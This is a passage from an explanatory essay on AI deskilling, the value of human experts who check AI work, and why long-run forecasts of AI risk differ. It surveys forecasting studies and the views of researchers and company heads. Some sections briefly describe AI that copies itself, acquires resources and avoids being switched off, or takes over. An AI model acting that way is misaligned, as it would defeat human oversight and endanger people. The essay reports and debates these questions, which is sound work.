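The researchers didn't assign doctors at random to use AI or go without it, so other explanations are possible. The patients may have differed between the two periods. The clinics were also much busier in the second period, when they did 1,382 colonoscopies, including 734 with AI, up from 795 in the first. Tired or hurried doctors might well miss more. Even if AI was the cause, the effect may have been a lapse in attention after a few months rather than a lasting loss of skill, and a lapse might be easier to reverse.

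Randomized trials give firmer evidence about people who are still learning. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics. Compared with students who never had a chatbot, those with an ordinary one did 48 percent better on practice problems but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice scores even more and did no clear harm to exam scores.

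Professionals can have the same trouble. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of software tools, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI users scored 50 percent on average and the others 67 percent. AI users who asked for explanations tended to do better than those who just accepted the code, although people who ask for explanations may be better learners anyway.

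These trials lasted hours or weeks, so they can't show what a whole career with AI would do to someone. AI can also teach, as it did when grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves. And if Clark and Chalmers are right that a reliable tool can be part of a person's mind, losing a skill that the tool provides might matter no more than forgetting phone numbers. But people would still need the skill of noticing when the tool is wrong, because they can't trust the tool to catch its own mistakes.

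Training can protect that skill. A clinic could ask doctors to do some examinations without AI, or to give their own opinion before seeing the AI's. Either would probably mean missing a few more growths today so that doctors catch more of the AI's mistakes later. Patients might reasonably object if the AI were so good that doctors rarely improved on it.

### Could interpreters become more valuable?

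The economist Filipe Campante thinks AI could make human experts more valuable even as it surpasses them. People need to know whether an impressive-looking answer is right, and the harder that is to judge, the more they need an expert's help.

He and three colleagues tested a version of this idea with readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a German newspaper. Some readers tried to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones, while others saw only real photographs and guessed where they came from. The first group then trusted all news less, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, but they visited its website more and were more likely to keep their subscriptions.

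This makes sense if readers care about how much a newspaper improves on their own judgment. Suppose you can spot 90 percent of fake photographs on your own and 95 percent with the newspaper's help, so the newspaper adds 5 points. If better fakes cut your score alone to 60 percent and your score with the newspaper to 80, the newspaper has become less reliable, but it now adds 20 points.

Mathematicians seem to be in a similar position to the newspaper. Najib Idrissi (2026) writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that he uses AI a great deal in his research, and that it can produce pages of sensible mathematics containing a single mistake that takes expertise to find. He asks other models to look for errors, but doesn't treat their agreement as confirmation, because they tend to make the same mistakes. As with the car forecasts, he can help even if each model is better than he is, as long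 as his errors are different enough from theirs.

But the newspaper in Campante's experiment had no AI competitor. If an AI could spot 90 percent of the fakes, a newspaper that helped its readers spot 80 percent would be useful only to people who didn't trust the AI. The same could happen to people who interpret mathematics. Campante doubts that OpenAI has proved its Navier–Stokes result, because even Tao finds the proof hard to follow, but Lean had already checked the theorem. Experts still had work to do. Hansen's team, for example, found that the written proof didn't match the code. But a small program had replaced experts on the narrower question of whether the theorem was true.

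Campante replies to the related objection that people may only need to know whether something works. He says experts would then be in demand to design and run the tests, as they do for new drugs. That seems right as long as people are better than AI at thinking of what could go wrong.

Interpreters could still be needed for trust after AI becomes more able than they are. Idrissi accepts that AI may one day make fewer mistakes than people, but asks how anyone would know it was still reliable if they had stopped checking. An update could make it worse, or somebody could start using it for problems it wasn't good at, so he wants independent checks to continue. An auditor doesn't have to be better at running a company than its directors, but she must understand accounts, and someone other than the company must vouch for her.

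However, a few auditors might be enough. If one mathematician's explanation can serve everyone who needs it, interpreters could become very valuable even if there were few jobs for them. Higher pay would give students a reason to learn by doing their own exercises instead of letting AI do them. But they would have to study for years without knowing whether anyone would still need an interpreter when they finished.

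## Why long-run forecasts differ so much

Forecasters who have thought hard about how far AI will go and how people will fare give answers that differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Those answers matter to, for example, a student deciding whether to spend years learning to interpret AI's work.

Long-run forecasts differ partly because a single number combines two estimates: the chance that AI will far surpass people, and the chance that people will lose out if it does. The three forecasters below are invented to illustrate this.

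| | AI far surpasses people | People then lose out | Both happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| Ben | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Carla | 20% | 50% | 10% |

Ben and Carla both think a bad outcome is unlikely, but for different reasons. Ben expects superhuman AI to treat people well, while Carla doubts that anyone will build it. If somebody built it tomorrow, Ben's estimate of the chance of a bad outcome would rise from 4.5 percent to 5, and Carla's from 10 percent to 50.

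The multiplication leaves out harm from AI that never far surpasses people. If Carla thinks there is a 5 percent chance that people will lose out even without superhuman AI, for example through gradual disempowerment, she should add 80% × 5% = 4 percentage points to her total.

Precise figures can also hide how little anyone knows. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance, rather than from the kind of randomness in rolling an ordinary die. If you know that one side of a die has a star and that three others might, the chance of rolling a star is somewhere between 1/6 and 4/6, and you have no good reason to pick a particular number in that range. Similarly, if someone can say only that the first factor is between 20 and 90 percent and the second between 5 and 70 percent, multiplying them gives anything from 1 to 63 percent.

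### Two groups that stayed apart

In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people because they disagreed about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. Neither group represents experts in general.

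The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median concerned participant gave 25 percent. By the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 percent. Little of even that shift came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of the attention AI risk had received since the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

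The two groups hardly differed on whether powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. Dividing each group's final estimate of catastrophe by these figures gives a rough chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives: 0.13 percent for the sceptics and 23 percent for the concerned. On these definitions, almost all of their disagreement was about what would happen to people after that.

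The first factor would explain more of the disagreement if surpassing people were defined more strictly. Several sceptics thought the last few percent of tasks might be the important ones, or that robots would lag far behind. The researchers asked both groups when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

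The deadline and the definition of a bad outcome mattered even more. The researchers also asked about a wider set of disasters, in which AI causes extinction, halves the human population or pushes average well-being below 4 out of 10. The median estimates follow.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

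A gap of more than a hundredfold between the forecasts almost disappears over a thousand years. (Medians for separate periods needn't add up to the median for the whole.) The sceptics expected trouble later and thought people would probably survive it. One of them said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

The participants also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would bring the two sides closer. The best question was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. One typical pair started 22.7 points apart. A yes would widen the gap to about 30 points, because it would alarm the concerned partner much more than the sceptic, and a no would narrow it to about 19. They thought a no was more likely, so they could expect the answer to bring them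 only about one point closer on average.

Mathematics was a worse test. The participants' forecasts implied that learning whether AI could solve new mathematical problems would leave a typical pair slightly further apart, so the proofs of 2026 probably would not have reconciled them.

Each group would have changed its view most if people it already trusted had changed theirs. The concerned participants would have worried much less if leading alignment researchers had halved their estimates of the risk, but seven of the nine sceptics who considered this said it would make no difference. The groups also reasoned from different precedents. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after people arrived.

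These are reasonable starting points, and after eight weeks of argument the participants couldn't determine which one fits AI. The sceptics wanted to see AI do something dangerous before they worried more, while the concerned participants feared that by then it might be too late to respond.

### What the surveys ask

The same institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry about once a month. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covers 339 experts. About half of the spread in their combined forecasts comes from disagreement among experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

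LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had replies from 277 of the panel's 339 experts, or about 82 percent. But these experts had already agreed to join the panel, and they may find AI more important than those who declined. The largest one-off survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 replies, from about 15 percent of the people invited.

That survey also showed how much the wording of a question can matter. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and that forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two dates should be much closer, because an occupation is largely a collection of tasks.

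LEAP also had a wording problem. An early question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked panellists what share of the panel would eventually choose each description. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as probabilities, but a panellist who expects 30 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" doesn't necessarily think rapid progress has a 30 percent chance. The institute corrected this after readers objected (discussion of *Introducing LEAP*).

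*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the newest results, from April and May 2026. Panellists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The question defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful mental tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert put the chance at 80 percent and expected this to happen around 2050, if it does.

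In the same survey, 57.5 percent of experts and 42 percent of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. These answers are limited evidence of their views on superintelligence, because the median expert does not expect even AGI within that period.

### How forecasters did in 2026

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI in mathematics. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance of this happening by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

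In LEAP's second wave, experts and superforecasters both gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by 2030. Each problem carries a million-dollar prize. AI systems proved the Navier–Stokes result about a year later, and the Riemann hypothesis two months after that.

The prize rules partly excuse the forecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland points out that the institute awarding the prizes recognizes a solution only once it has been published for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it. So a forecaster who expected the proof in 2029 could still have given a low probability for 2030.

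Forecasts made after the Navier–Stokes proof are harder to excuse. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters gave a 10 percent chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that forecasters on Metaculus expected the Riemann proof in the 2040s as recently as July, and around 2035 just before it appeared. He thinks the error looks worse than it was, because many users of the site rarely update their forecasts. But Tao, a leading expert on the subject, suggested "maybe 2050" only 35 days before the announcement. Claude did no better, giving a 0.05 percent chance when asked about a proof within about 40 days.

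A few people did expect it. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet $200 at even odds that somebody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and the mathematician Daniel Litt bet against him. Schwartz won less than six weeks before the deadline.

Forecasters have also expected AI to progress faster than it did. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. So the errors of 2026 are a good reason to distrust confident predictions of slow progress, but they don't show that the fastest forecast is always the best.

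The AI Futures Project now has one of the fastest forecasts. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his date for AI that could replace a leading company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's dates barely changed in August.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50 percent chance that AI able to replace the best researchers would arrive before 2029.

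Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. They calculate that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. The most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given this less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. They were right to revise their forecast after such a surprise, but METR's estimate covers only one company, and the true pace could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one.

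Mowshowitz replies in *Quickly, There's No Time* that an AI researcher of this kind has slightly less than a 50 percent chance of arriving in 2027. He adds that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can move such dates a long way. For example, if AI needs to become 16 times better by some measure, it must double four times. That would take 16 months if each doubling took four months, but three years if each took nine.

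### Being right about speed is not enough

Anyone who underestimated AI this badly should probably raise their first factor, though it's less clear by how much. Yudkowsky calls the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary", meaning the result people named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. He thinks the methods that proved it should make AI good at anything people can test conclusively, including improving AI. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that this ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so an AI could prove the hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding.

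Even if Yudkowsky is right about this, Ben can raise his first factor to 100 percent and still get only a 5 percent chance that people will lose out. People who foresaw rapid progress disagree about the outcome as widely as anyone else. At the start of 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Yudkowsky had been telling people since at least 2024 to expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But Yudkowsky wants to stop the development of superintelligence, while Hassabis is trying to build it safely.

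The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* examined 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers were known by 2025. It found little connection between how accurate people had been on these questions and how much long-term risk they saw. This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, since the questions covered three years and many had nothing to do with AI.

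Speed could still affect the second factor, because fast progress leaves people less time to respond. But Rosenberg and colleagues found that people disagree about whether fast change would mean more or less risk of catastrophe. They asked how a year of more than 15 percent growth in the world economy by 2070 would affect that risk. Ten of the 22 participants thought it would mean more risk, eight thought less, and four saw no effect. Such growth would show that AI was very powerful, but it might also show that people had learned to control it.

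Losing control of AI and going extinct are also separate outcomes. According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. But Christiano has argued that an AI that took over might still spare people, so someone could agree with his timeline and be much more or much less worried about extinction than he is.

### What the heads of AI companies expect

LEAP's first report, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, contrasts company leaders who forecast cures for all diseases by the 2030s with sceptics who expect a modest boost to productivity. The leaders are more guarded in their own essays than this suggests.

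In "The Gentle Singularity" (2025), Sam Altman writes that the AI takeoff has already started. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear while the world grows rich fast enough to try policies it could never afford before. Yet he thinks people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. He says people must first solve alignment, then make superintelligence cheap and stop any one person, company or country from controlling too much of it. So he treats the first factor as close to settled and the second as a problem people can solve.

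Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) describes the most detailed hopes. He suggests that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, curing most diseases and perhaps doubling the human lifespan. His "The Adolescence of Technology" (2026) covers what could go wrong first, including AI with bad aims, terrorists who use AI to make weapons, and governments that use it to seize power. In September 2025 he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent, which is close to the concerned group's estimate, although he didn't say exactly what would count.

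Both men have an interest in what people believe about AI. They need investors to pay for enormous data centres, and promising to cure cancer helps attract them. Warnings can help too, because they imply that the product works and may lead to strict rules that smaller rivals could find harder to follow. But both men also see models that the public hasn't seen. Mayland took Hassabis's remark seriously rather than dismissing it as promotion, and put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2030 at 40 percent, twice the panel's figure. Hassabis was wrong by only a few months, although OpenAI was the first to solve one.

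The heads of AI laboratories can learn from unreleased models what AI will soon be able to do, which is a reason to listen to them about how fast it will advance. It is a weaker reason to trust them about the outcome, because they can't learn from those models how a superintelligence would treat people.

### Would AI successors count as success?

People who agree about what will happen can still disagree about whether it is good. Some participants in Rosenberg's study said they wouldn't necessarily mind if AI displaced humans as the main force shaping the future. Moravec, who called intelligent machines our "mind children", was content for people to fade away eventually. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the method by which AI learns from rewards, told Patel in 2025 that succession by digital or enhanced minds is inevitable, and he encourages people to take pride in it.

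The philosopher Derek Shiller goes further in "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (2017). Most people accept that they should make sacrifices so that future generations can have better lives. Shiller supposes that we could create artificial beings whose lives would be much better than any human's. He argues that if these beings would use the planet's resources better than our descendants would, we should arrange for humanity to die out and leave the planet to them.

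His argument works only if the successors have experiences. If they only behaved as though they were happy, the replacement would destroy everything that made the world worth living in, and nobody has a reliable test for telling whether a being is happy or just acting that way. The argument also assumes that only the quality of lives matters, not whose they are. Bernard Williams rejected that assumption in "The Human Prejudice" (2006). He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us, and thought a person who heard their reasons could still properly side with humanity.

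Many people would count it as a loss if machines made all the important decisions, even if everybody lived comfortably. Others would be happy with a life like the one in *Deep Utopia*. Suppose two people agree that AI has a 90 percent chance of far surpassing us. They also agree that, if it does, there is a 20 percent chance that everyone dies, a 60 percent chance that people live well without control, and a 20 percent chance that people stay in charge. One counts only death as a loss and reports a risk of 90% × 20% = 18%. The other also counts losing control and reports 90% × 80% = 72%. Someone who agreed with Shiller might report less than 18 percent if the machines that outlived us were likely to be happy.
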